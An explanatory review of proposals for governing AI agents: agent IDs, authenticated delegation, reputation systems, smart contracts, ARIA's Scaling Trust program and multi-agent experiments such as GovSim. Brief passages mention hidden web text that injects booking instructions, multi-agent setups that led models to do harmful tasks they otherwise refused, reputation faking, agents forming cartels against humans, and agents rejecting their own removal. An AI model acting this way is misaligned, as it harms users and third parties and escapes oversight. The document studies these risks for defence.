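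The recipient of an ID also needs to know that it is genuine. An attacker could alter it in transit, invent one and claim that a well-known deployer issued it, or attach another agent's real ID to a malicious agent. Existing technology can defend against each attack. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, a digital signature shows who issued the ID, and a further cryptographic link can tie the ID to a particular message so that it can't be used with any other. These measures don't show that the information in the ID is true. For example, Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

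Users and deployers have little reason to volunteer for any of this, so others would have to demand it. A bank could require an ID before letting an agent move a large sum. A company's software could warn employees about agents without IDs, much as web browsers warn people about insecure sites. Websites could let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that keep out bots. Governments could make IDs compulsory for the riskiest services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards under which agents identify themselves and the developer accountable for them. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use most services, perhaps at a slower rate.

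### Tracing a bad booking

No one has yet reported using such an ID to settle a real dispute, so this example is hypothetical. A company called Northfield asks its AI assistant to book one hall for a staff dinner, for up to $2,000 payable on the night. The assistant creates twelve sub-agents to contact twelve venues. All twelve make a booking, and eleven cancellations then fail to go through. One of those eleven venues had turned away another customer, so its hall is empty on the night and it loses $2,000.

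The trail began when the assistant created the sub-agents and the deployer gave each one an ID that names the deployer and links to the assistant's ID. The sub-agent that made the booking sent its ID with the request. The venue's software checked the deployer's signature and stored the ID with the booking.

The venue can therefore see which company to contact, though it can't see who the customer was. It reports the ID to the deployer. Other venues do the same, and although each dealt with a different sub-agent, the links all lead back to one assistant. The deployer stops the assistant before it books anything else, then looks up the ID in its internal records and finds Northfield's account. It may refuse to name Northfield without a court order. Once the venue has an order, it can make a claim against Northfield.

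Identifying the principal doesn't determine who should pay. If the log shows that Northfield asked the assistant to hold as many halls as possible, Northfield is the obvious party to hold liable. If Northfield asked for one hall and the software failed, the venue or Northfield may have a claim against the deployer. If hidden text on a website told the assistant to book every hall in town, whoever planted the text is responsible but has no ID. A separate branch of this research covers how to make the responsible party pay.

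Tracing can also fail if the deployer deleted its log in the months between the booking and the dinner, if the customer opened the account under a false name, or if the venue took the booking through an ordinary web form with no field for an ID.

Older methods would sometimes work just as well. If the venue had asked for a deposit, it would have been able to trace the payment to Northfield without any agent ID. In a similar case involving scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace the caller through internet addresses, so IDs would mainly save time. In the hall example, the ID is most useful for linking twelve bookings that otherwise look unrelated, and for stopping the assistant that made them.

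### Proving that somebody authorised the agent

Authenticated delegation is meant to help the venue before something goes wrong, by proving who authorised the agent and within what limits, whereas an ID helps afterwards. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-wrote, extends the technology that already lets people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing a password.

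Their design uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user, as an ordinary online login does. The second identifies the agent and can carry an agent ID of the kind Chan proposes. The third, the delegation token, is new. The user signs it to link the other two, and it specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that trusts the identity provider (the company that confirmed who the user is) can check all three before accepting a request.

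South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's plain instructions into exact rules about which files, accounts and websites the agent may use. The user then checks the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. A language model enforcing the limits by itself could be manipulated by hidden instructions, and words such as "sensitive data" are too vague for it to apply reliably. The main weakness of the proposal is that the user may miss a mistake in a long list of rules or approve every request out of habit.

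The approach also fits existing law. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's unauthorized deal can bind its principal if a reasonable outsider would have assumed the agent had permission. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada denied liability for information from its website's chatbot. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. A delegation token would let outsiders check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

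However, delegation would not have saved the venue in the Northfield case. Each of the twelve venues would have received a valid token for one hall at up to $2,000, and each booking was within that limit, though together they came to $24,000. To enforce a limit of one hall, a system has to count bookings across all the venues. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this for organisations. It checks each request against a central record of what the agent may do, sets aside part of the total allowance, and then issues a single-use credential. The first booking would use up Northfield's allowance, and the system would refuse the second.

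Payment companies have a commercial reason to want this, because they need to know whether a customer approved a purchase. *Provable Authority* lists three recent industry protocols. Google's protocol records the user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the details of the transaction, Visa's lets merchants check that an agent is genuine, and one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe standardises checkout.

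| | Agent ID | Authenticated delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Which agent is this, and whom can I contact about it? | Who authorised this agent, and to do what? |
| **Normally issued by** | The deployer | The user, with an identity provider |
| **User's identity** | Can stay hidden from the other party | Linked to the authorisation |
| **What it can't show** | Whether anyone approved the action | Whether the action is wise or harmless |

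### What deployed agents reveal

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents, and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. For the second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each as of 31 December 2025. The sample contains 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 business platforms.

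| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes stable labels and internet addresses that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Agent presents itself to websites as an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Agent signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Developer documents safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

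Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. This falls short of what Chan and colleagues proposed, because a website can tell from the signature that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which of the many running copies sent it. Of the 240 entries on safety (eight for each agent), 135 (56 percent) were empty.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so these figures describe only what companies publish, which may differ from what their agents do. Their statement that most agents do not disclose that they are AI is based on missing documentation for 21 agents, some of which may disclose it in practice. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. The sample also leaves out small and private projects, where documentation is probably no better.

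Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, so it need not obey a website's rules for bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. As long as websites turn away agents that identify themselves, some developers will have a reason not to identify theirs. This is a good argument for offering benefits to agents with IDs, as Chan and colleagues suggest, as well as penalising those without.

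### Surveillance, forgery, copies and gatekeepers

The first worry about these measures is privacy. If an agent handles most of a person's shopping, letters and appointments, records of its activity reveal much of what the person does. Websites could recognise the same ID on each visit and build a profile, as they now do with cookies. A government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind an ID. Companies might also add personal details to IDs to predict fraud, and then wrongly refuse service to whole groups of people. Authenticated delegation carries a similar risk, because an identity provider such as Google or Facebook could track a user's agents across services.

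To protect users' privacy, Chan and colleagues would collect less data where the risk is lower, publish only summary statistics where those are enough, and release a named user's records only when an investigator shows a compelling need. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only one fact about the user, such as that they are an adult. These precautions would do a lot to protect users from curious companies, but less to protect them from a determined government. The police could identify a dissident with the same lookup that the venue uses to identify Northfield, so the protection depends on the courts that control access.

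Forged IDs could do more harm than no IDs if people trust IDs too much. An attacker could send spam under somebody else's ID, and the innocent user who got blamed might not know how to prove that the ID system had failed. Chan and colleagues say that investigators should never treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that everyone who relies on an ID should learn quickly when an attacker has compromised it. People might also lend their IDs, just as some adults buy alcohol for teenagers. The threat of a damaged record would discourage some lenders, but *IDs for AI Systems* offers no way to prevent lending.

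Another difficulty is that agents can be copied. A user whose agent has a long list of incidents can paste its history into a new session and get an almost identical agent with a clean ID. The deployer could catch this by comparing the contents of all a user's sessions, but that would be intrusive, and Chan and colleagues would consider it only where the stakes are high. It also wouldn't work for agents that users run themselves. A record of past behavior is therefore of little use if it is tied only to the instance. Tying it to the user would fix this but further reduce the user's privacy.

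The last objection is that requiring identifiers could give approved deployers power over users. If useful services accept only agents from these deployers, users will have to go to them, no matter what data they collect or how badly their agents handle less common languages. Chan and colleagues propose free tools for attaching identifiers to agents that people run at home, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues security certificates to websites. They would also require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and start with voluntary standards.

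These replies conflict. If anyone can get an ID for free in a minute, the market stays open, but fraudsters can get IDs too. If the issuer verifies each applicant's legal identity, fraud becomes harder, but the issuer becomes a gatekeeper. Voluntary standards postpone the choice, but Chan and colleagues admit that such standards may reveal little about malicious use. They suggest strict checks for a few dangerous services and light ones elsewhere, which is probably the best compromise, although preventing everyday nuisances such as the twelve bookings would still depend mostly on deployers' goodwill.

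### Rules written for products

Governments could settle some of this by law, but existing laws may not suit agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, drafted before agents were in wide use. The Act treats an AI system much like a product, with a stable level of risk and a clear division of duties between the company that builds it and the company that uses it.

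Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An assistant that books halls would probably not be high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which system it is or whom it acts for.

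Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third deploys it, and each knows things the others don't. For example, business platforms in the AI Agent Index can't foresee how their customers will use an agent, and the customers can't inspect the model inside it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that making providers disclose more won't fix this division of responsibility, and they doubt that occasional checks by regulators can keep up with agents that act continuously. IDs and logs would give regulators something to check between inspections, but reading them takes technical expertise that Gardhouse and colleagues think governments are struggling to pay for.

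The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, approached the problem from the perspective of companies that use agents. Its report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. With each tier, the organisation that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

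The need for agent IDs and the ability to require them vary by tier. A company that runs all the agents itself hardly needs IDs because it can read its own records. A marketplace can require them as a condition of entry, as Google DeepMind's proposals do. IDs would be most useful on the open internet, where a venue may know nothing about the agent that contacts it, but no operator there can insist on them. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that their other controls depend on, and standards bodies have begun to address the issue.

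## Agreements, reputation and redress between agents

An agent ID would have helped the venue in the Northfield example find out whose assistant had booked its hall, but it would not have warned the venue that the assistant tended to overbook or recovered the $2,000. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identification as one part of a larger system. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that shape how agents deal with each other and with the rest of the world. This infrastructure has three functions: attribution links actions to agents and to the people responsible for them, interaction infrastructure shapes what agents do together, and response infrastructure detects and repairs harm.

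Chan and colleagues compare work on individual agents to driver training, which makes better drivers but doesn't remove the need for traffic lights. A company can't train its supplier's agent, for example, so it may want outside assurance before dealing with that agent. Infrastructure can also support training, because developers would have a reason to add safeguards if other agents refused to deal with any agent that lacked certified ones.

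### Making promises binding

A commitment device is anything that enforces a promise, such as a legal contract or an escrow account, where a third party holds money until both sides have done their part. Assurance contracts are also commitment devices. They require people to pay only if enough others do, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter.

Many existing devices rely on courts or social pressure, and it is unclear how reliably agents respond to either. Chan and colleagues therefore expect more in the short term from smart contracts, agreements written as code that runs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. If A's agent puts money into a smart contract, B's agent can read the code and see when the money will move.

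Other promises are easier to escape. A developer could modify an agent so that it must keep its promises, but its user could then switch it off. Agents may also make binding promises by mistake, such as committing money to a project that the user doesn't support.

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models can use such devices. Six models played four social dilemmas, in every combination, under different added rules. Under one rule, players could let a mediator decide for them, and they all knew its plan. For the two purchasing agents that can pad their orders, the mediator might order honestly if both delegate and pad the order if only one does. If A delegates, B gets 3 by also delegating but only 1 by padding, so both can safely delegate. Under another rule, players agreed on contracts that set payments between them based on their actions. The agents proposed and voted on the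 mediators and contracts.

| Added rule | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | Share after a simulated shift to higher-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent records | 32% | Not measured |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
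| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every added rule in the table can sustain full cooperation among players who look far enough ahead, though universal defection also remains stable. The large differences therefore come from how the models used the rules. The experiment shows that models can agree on a useful contract, but the game's software enforced the contracts by moving the points automatically. The experiment doesn't address who would enforce a contract outside a game.

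### Buying and abandoning reputations

Reputation is meant to deter cheating where nobody enforces agreements. An agent that cheats one partner loses business with the next, provided that the next partner learns of it and responds sensibly. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested often failed to respond sensibly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

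Faked records are a bigger problem. The beta reputation system, one of three scoring methods in the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), turns feedback into a trust score. In its simplest form, an agent with *g* good reports and *b* bad ones scores (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2). Eight good reports and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. If the owner adds 30 fake good reports, the score rises to 39/42, or 0.93. An agent with two good reports and eight bad ones scores 0.25, but a newcomer with no reports scores 0.5, so the owner of the low-scoring agent can double its score by registering a copy under a new name.

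*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how ERC-8004 was used from its launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. The standard lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and review other people's agents. More than 170,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains in the study.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
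| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

At these prices, the 30 fake reports would cost about eight cents on Base. ERC-8004 forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can review them from a new account. The scores also mix different measures, since one reviewer may rate an agent's uptime and another its success rate. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record and put a different agent behind it.

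The flags are based on patterns of activity and don't prove fraud in each case. Many registrations were also empty placeholders in a market only months old, so the figures may be a poor guide to reviews on an established shopping site that checks purchases. They do show that a public, permanent record of reviews is of little use if anyone can add to it for less than a cent.

One remedy is to accept a review only with proof of payment. More than 98 percent of reviews on the three blockchains had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026). But a fraudster could still pay one of their own accounts from another and lose only the fees. *AgentValve* instead limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of fake ones. If honest agents have extended $500 of credit to a fraudster who then creates a thousand new identities, those identities would have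 to share that $500. A fraudster who earns real trust can still abuse it once.

### Reporting harm and undoing it

Incident reports would cover harm that no single company can see. If one agent sends another a malicious instruction, the company running the first agent may never learn what happened next. Chan and colleagues propose that agents file reports about each other, especially about agents that people run on their own computers, because only the other party to an interaction can observe those agents.

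Agents can also write many convincing false reports, which an attacker could use to distract investigators from a real incident. Tying each report to a verified person would help, but would also discourage some honest witnesses. Companies may hesitate to report their own failures. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would make it easier for them to come forward, though Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require some government involvement. They noted in 2025 that existing public databases of AI incidents came with no commitment from anyone to respond.

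Rollbacks would void or reverse what an agent has done, much as a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Two users might also let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But rollbacks cannot undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, and merchants dislike sales that may later be reversed.

Easy reversals can also make users careless. Suppose checking an agent's purchase costs a user $5 and removes a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 mistake. The check is worthwhile because the expected loss without it is $10. If someone else covers the whole loss, the user saves $5 by skipping the check. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as a remedy. With a $600 deductible, the user's expected loss without the check is $6, so checking is worthwhile again.

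These response tools are less developed than the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behavior as less mature. These tools also conflict with commitment devices, because a payment is a weaker promise if someone can reverse it.

### Scaling Trust: contracts without intermediaries

The British research funder ARIA has built a program around agreements that need no outside enforcer. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco set out its thesis that agents should be able to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". They use "contract" to include any secure procedure that two parties agree to follow. They leave the work of making agents aligned and intelligent to the rest of the industry, and think work on coordination can begin even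 with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

Two technologies together might allow agents to make contracts that people can't make now. Programmable cryptography can compute on encrypted data, or prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware can do similar things today, with weaker guarantees. A lender's agent could read a customer's financial history, make its decision, and then prove that it had deleted the data. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for driving down their street, a deal too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

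Under this plan, an agent would turn its user's vague wishes into an exact security policy, negotiate a joint policy with the other side, choose or design a protocol to carry it out, and report back in a form the user can verify. ARIA funds both open-source tools for these steps and fundamental research, including work on physical evidence, such as how an agent can know that a sensor reading is authentic.

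The third part of the program is an arena for public competitions. The thesis describes challenges that score agents on finishing a task and respecting their security policies. In one, agents would earn points for finding which items their private datasets have in common and lose points if anyone learned more than that. Red teams would try to make other agents break their policies. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page now describes a physical space in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading and operating machines. ARIA first planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's tender notice *ARIA* (2026). It now expects to open the arena, which is the main test of the thesis, in early 2027.

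In an exploratory project, Samuele Marro and two colleagues had language-model agents negotiate agreements and write them as smart contracts. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says this creates enforcement systems that "cannot be undermined". That applies at most to the code, which a blockchain will execute even if the agents wrote it badly. The project also involved only two agents at a time.

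### One contract, with and without a third party

One method in ARIA's thesis is to design a protocol as if a trusted third party existed, then replace that party with cryptography. The two purchasing agents can illustrate both steps. Each company gains $30,000 if both order honestly and $10,000 if both pad their orders. If only one pads, it gains $50,000 and the other gains nothing.

Suppose an escrow company offers to hold a deposit of 3 from each side. The deal starts only if both deposits arrive by noon. Otherwise each side gets its money back, so neither agent takes a risk by going first. The escrow company then reads both factories' production plans in confidence and compares them with the orders. A company that ordered what it needed gets its deposit back, but if it padded its order, the deposit goes to the other company.

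| | B orders what it needs | B pads its order |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders what it needs** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A pads its order** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does better by ordering honestly, whatever the other does. Any deposit above 2 has this effect, because it removes the extra gain an agent would get from being the only one to pad its order.

Without the escrow company, A's agent writes the same rules as a smart contract, and B's agent reads the code. Each agent submits its deposit and a sealed digital fingerprint of its factory's plan, which fixes the plan without revealing it. The supplier's system signs a record of each order. Each agent then submits a cryptographic proof that its signed order is no larger than the need in its sealed plan. The code returns the deposit of any agent with a valid proof and treats any agent that submits no proof as having padded its order.

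| Job | Escrow company | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the deposits | Keeps them in an account | Locks them in code |
| Compare orders with plans | Reads both plans in confidence | Checks proofs without seeing the plans |
| Catch a false plan | Can send an auditor to the factory | Can't, unless someone supplies trusted evidence |
| Correct an error | Can hear an appeal | Follows the code, unless the code provides for appeals |

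The code does the first two jobs well. It still depends on the supplier for an honest record of the orders, so it reduces what the companies have to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it. It also can't detect whether a factory sealed an inflated plan. Chan and colleagues likewise note that smart contracts in general are of no use for facts about the world without a reliable digital source. Errors are also expensive. If A's server fails on the day the proof is due, A loses $30,000 even though its order was honest.

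### Who can step in?

ARIA argues against intermediaries because, if two people's agents can deal with each other only through a shared platform, its owner controls their identities, sets the rules and fees, and can see everything. In ARIA's view, direct contracts would let each agent keep its user's information private and prevent any company from shutting a user out.

The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* takes the opposite view, starting from disputes. It points out that a blockchain can prove that a particular digital key signed a contract, but not that the key belongs to the finance chief of a company that a court can reach. The association earns money from settling disputes, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the gap is real. Chan and colleagues want to link agents to legal entities for the same reason.

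*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (Shi and Joo, 2025) aims to settle disputes without a central authority. An agent that does a task stakes money on its result. Anyone can stake money against it, verifiers then check the work, and the side that was wrong loses its stake. This depends on people having a reason to inspect results. If an inspection costs 5 and a successful challenger collects 20, inspecting results at random is profitable only when more than a quarter of them are wrong. A lower error rate could therefore persist unless someone pays for extra checks.

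Protocols that need no one's permission are most attractive for small, frequent deals between willing parties over facts that computers can verify, and least convincing when a contract harms people outside it. The purchasing agents' contract would work equally well if it punished high bids instead of padded orders, and it would then enforce a buyers' cartel against the supplier. An escrow company could refuse to take part, and a competition authority could question the company if it agreed. A smart contract would enforce the cartel and could hide the bids. ARIA's list of risks for its program includes agents using cryptography to form cartels against humans, and ARIA has not settled who should make rules for the whole system. The arena will test contracts without intermediaries, but ARIA's plan for it includes one, an oversight board that would rule on changes to the challenges.

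### Build something new, or harden what exists?

In a joint funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and their partners favor building on protocols that companies already use over designing new systems from scratch. They argue that protocols such as Agent2Agent are spreading quickly, tend to put usefulness ahead of security, and become more valuable and harder to leave as more companies join. The funders conclude that safety can't wait, and that stress-testing and strengthening these protocols is a more promising use of money than replacing them. They ask for reputation systems that resist manipulation, procedures for ending a failed agreement, and conditional commitments like the one above.

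Chan and colleagues use the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet, to show how hard it is to replace a bad protocol. It lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routes has been slow to spread. This supports the funders' wish to act early, but it is also a reason to doubt that hardening existing systems will be easy, because the verifiable version was an attempt to do that.

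Hardening is easier if one company can do it alone. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) explores a verification layer that would work with Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) without retraining any model. Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, whereas IDs and communication protocols need wide recognition.

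The funders' choice also has a political drawback, because strengthening the leading protocols helps the companies behind them. Google, which created Agent2Agent, is connected to two of the call's five funders. A dominant company may also prefer a reputation system that rivals can't read. Restaurants, for example, can't move their Yelp reviews to Google. Security work on an established protocol would do little to change this unless it also let users take their agents' records elsewhere.

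## University labs: theory and experiments on groups of agents

Nobody can yet predict well how large groups of agents will behave once they have IDs, reputation scores and contracts, so it is unclear whether these measures make agents safer. Some university researchers think group behavior needs its own science. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a team that included Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford gave harmful tasks to groups of agents built on six language models, and varied the agents' roles, their memory and who could message whom. Changing only the group's organisation could lead the same model to carry out a task it had otherwise refused. The safest arrangement in one setting was the riskiest in another, so the team had no safe design to recommend.

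### Five approaches

Five university groups approach the subject in different ways. All of them have received grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University works on game theory and decision theory for advanced agents. Economists developed standard game theory for people and companies, which can't read each other's minds, whereas software agents can be copied, simulated or inspected. The joint funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners cites Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld for the point that these properties make some familiar problems harder but also allow new solutions.

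The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how inspection, where programs read each other's code before acting, can make cooperation stable. Suppose the two companies that buy the same scarce component each submit a program to order it, and each program can inspect the other. A's program orders honestly if B's program is identical to it, and pads its order otherwise. If B submits the same program, both order honestly and each company gains 3. If B submits anything else, A's program pads, and B gains at most 1. Neither company can do better by changing its program alone, even though the programs meet only once and no court or escrow company enforces honest ordering. The rule is brittle, since a difference of one character would make two equally honest programs pad against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld's work on safe Pareto improvements, described earlier, also depends on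 inspection.

Suppose A's agent thinks that B's agent will make the same choice as it does with probability *p*, and the opposite choice otherwise. A's agent then gets 3*p* on average by being honest and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) by padding, so honesty is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Some decision theorists accept this as a reason to be honest when the other agent is a near copy. Others object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A still gains by padding whatever B's agent does. The disagreement matters in practice to a developer that runs thousands of copies of one agent.

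Current technology doesn't fully meet either argument's assumptions. Nobody can read a language model's parameters and see what it will do. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many language models vary their answers even under settings that should prevent this, so two copies of a model may choose differently.

Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford studies agents that learn from one another and sometimes try to influence what the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Suppose the two companies order every month, and B's agent finds out by trial and error which habit earns the most. If A's agent always pads, B's agent learns to pad as well, and each company gains 1 a month. A's agent could instead start honestly and then copy whatever B's agent did the month before. Constant padding would then earn B 5 once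 and 1 a month afterward, alternating would average 2.5 a month, and constant honesty would earn 3 a month. B's agent will learn to order honestly if it tries each habit for long enough. Opponent shaping can also do harm, since an agent could use it to teach a rival to give way.

Schroeder de Witt joined this lab as its first postdoctoral researcher and now works on multi-agent security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) defines this field as covering threats that arise or grow when agents interact, defences against those threats, and the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination.

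At the University of Michigan, Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty are working on how to measure cooperation. They want to judge agents by outcomes, which rewards competence as well as goodwill. By this standard, an agent that finds a delivery date worth $50 more to its partner, at no cost to itself, cooperates better than one that generously gives up $10 so that its partner gains $10. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation wants to separate an agent's motives from its skill. The Michigan approach seems more useful for choosing between today's agents, and Tilli's for predicting how a more capable successor will behave.

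Wolfram Barfuss, at the University of Bonn, applies ideas from complex systems research to large groups of learning agents. He uses public goods games, in which each player decides whether to pay into a common pot. Suppose each of five agents has $1, and the game triples whatever they pay in and divides it equally. An agent that contributes gets back only 60 cents of its own dollar, but if all five contribute, each ends up with $3. With 100 agents, a contributor gets back only 3 cents of its dollar, though each would still end up with $3 if everyone contributed. Barfuss wants to know when agents learn to contribute anyway, without being designed to. This is hard to predict from one agent's learning rule because the agents are all adapting to each other.

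Max Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington, studies how self-interested agents develop norms and how talking to each other helps them keep those norms. He co-wrote GovSim, the shared-resource simulation mentioned earlier.

### Sharing a lake

In the GovSim fishing scenario from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month.

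Each model played 15 runs, five in each of three scenarios, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o had the most successes, with eight, and Claude 3 Opus had seven. Eight of the 13 models in the main results had none. Agents that could talk overused the resource 21 percent less than agents that couldn't, and most of their talk was negotiation.

The successful groups were also fragile. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents establish a routine over three months, then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

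Piatti and colleagues blamed most failures on the models' inability to think through the long-term effects of their catches. If they were right, better reasoning should have fixed the problem, but later evidence is less encouraging. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports tests of eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, in a similar game where some agents have more power than others. OpenAI's o4-mini answered several kinds of question about the resource almost perfectly, but its groups did not last as long as those of some other models. At least when power is unequal, knowing the sustainable catch is evidently not enough to make agents stick to it.

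Institutions may help more. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elections to GovSim and reports that groups had the best survival and welfare with an elected group policy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) went further by letting agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each law, the agents voted on it, and the simulation enforced it. Rehm, who works at Meta, tested eight models from four providers, though not the strongest available at the time.

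He also made the game harsher. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings don't cover this. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without any agent dropping out. Each figure is based on 40 runs.

| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end | Fish that five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
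| Shrinking, with just enough over the whole game | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking, with too little for everyone | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference. The first row can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's similar 53 percent in 2024, because the original game had no starvation.

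In the third lake, a group can survive by voting a member out, which Rehm doesn't count as starvation. Across all three lakes, agents often proposed laws to remove a member but almost never passed them if the ballot named the agent to be removed. Rehm then replayed a single removal law under controlled conditions. It passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. On another ballot, one sentence of framing raised agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Results from a single wording of a game are therefore weak evidence of how agents will vote, fish or bargain elsewhere.

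Starting the group in the third lake with a shared reserve of 100 fish worked better than laws alone. Its success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, though the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve. Letting the models reason at length before acting had an equally large effect, but every resulting success involved removing an agent.

### Cooperating with strangers

All the agents in a GovSim run use the same model, unlike in a world where agents work for different people or organizations. The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Researchers from universities, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind ran the contest.

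Twenty-five teams entered the contest. Every agent had to run on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better model. The teams wrote the program around the model, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. Their agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played short games on a reality show.

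Teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on 14 hidden ones. In some, most of the characters were copies of the team's agent, which tested whether its way of cooperating still worked with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent joined a group of characters that the organisers had written and had to work out the group's customs.

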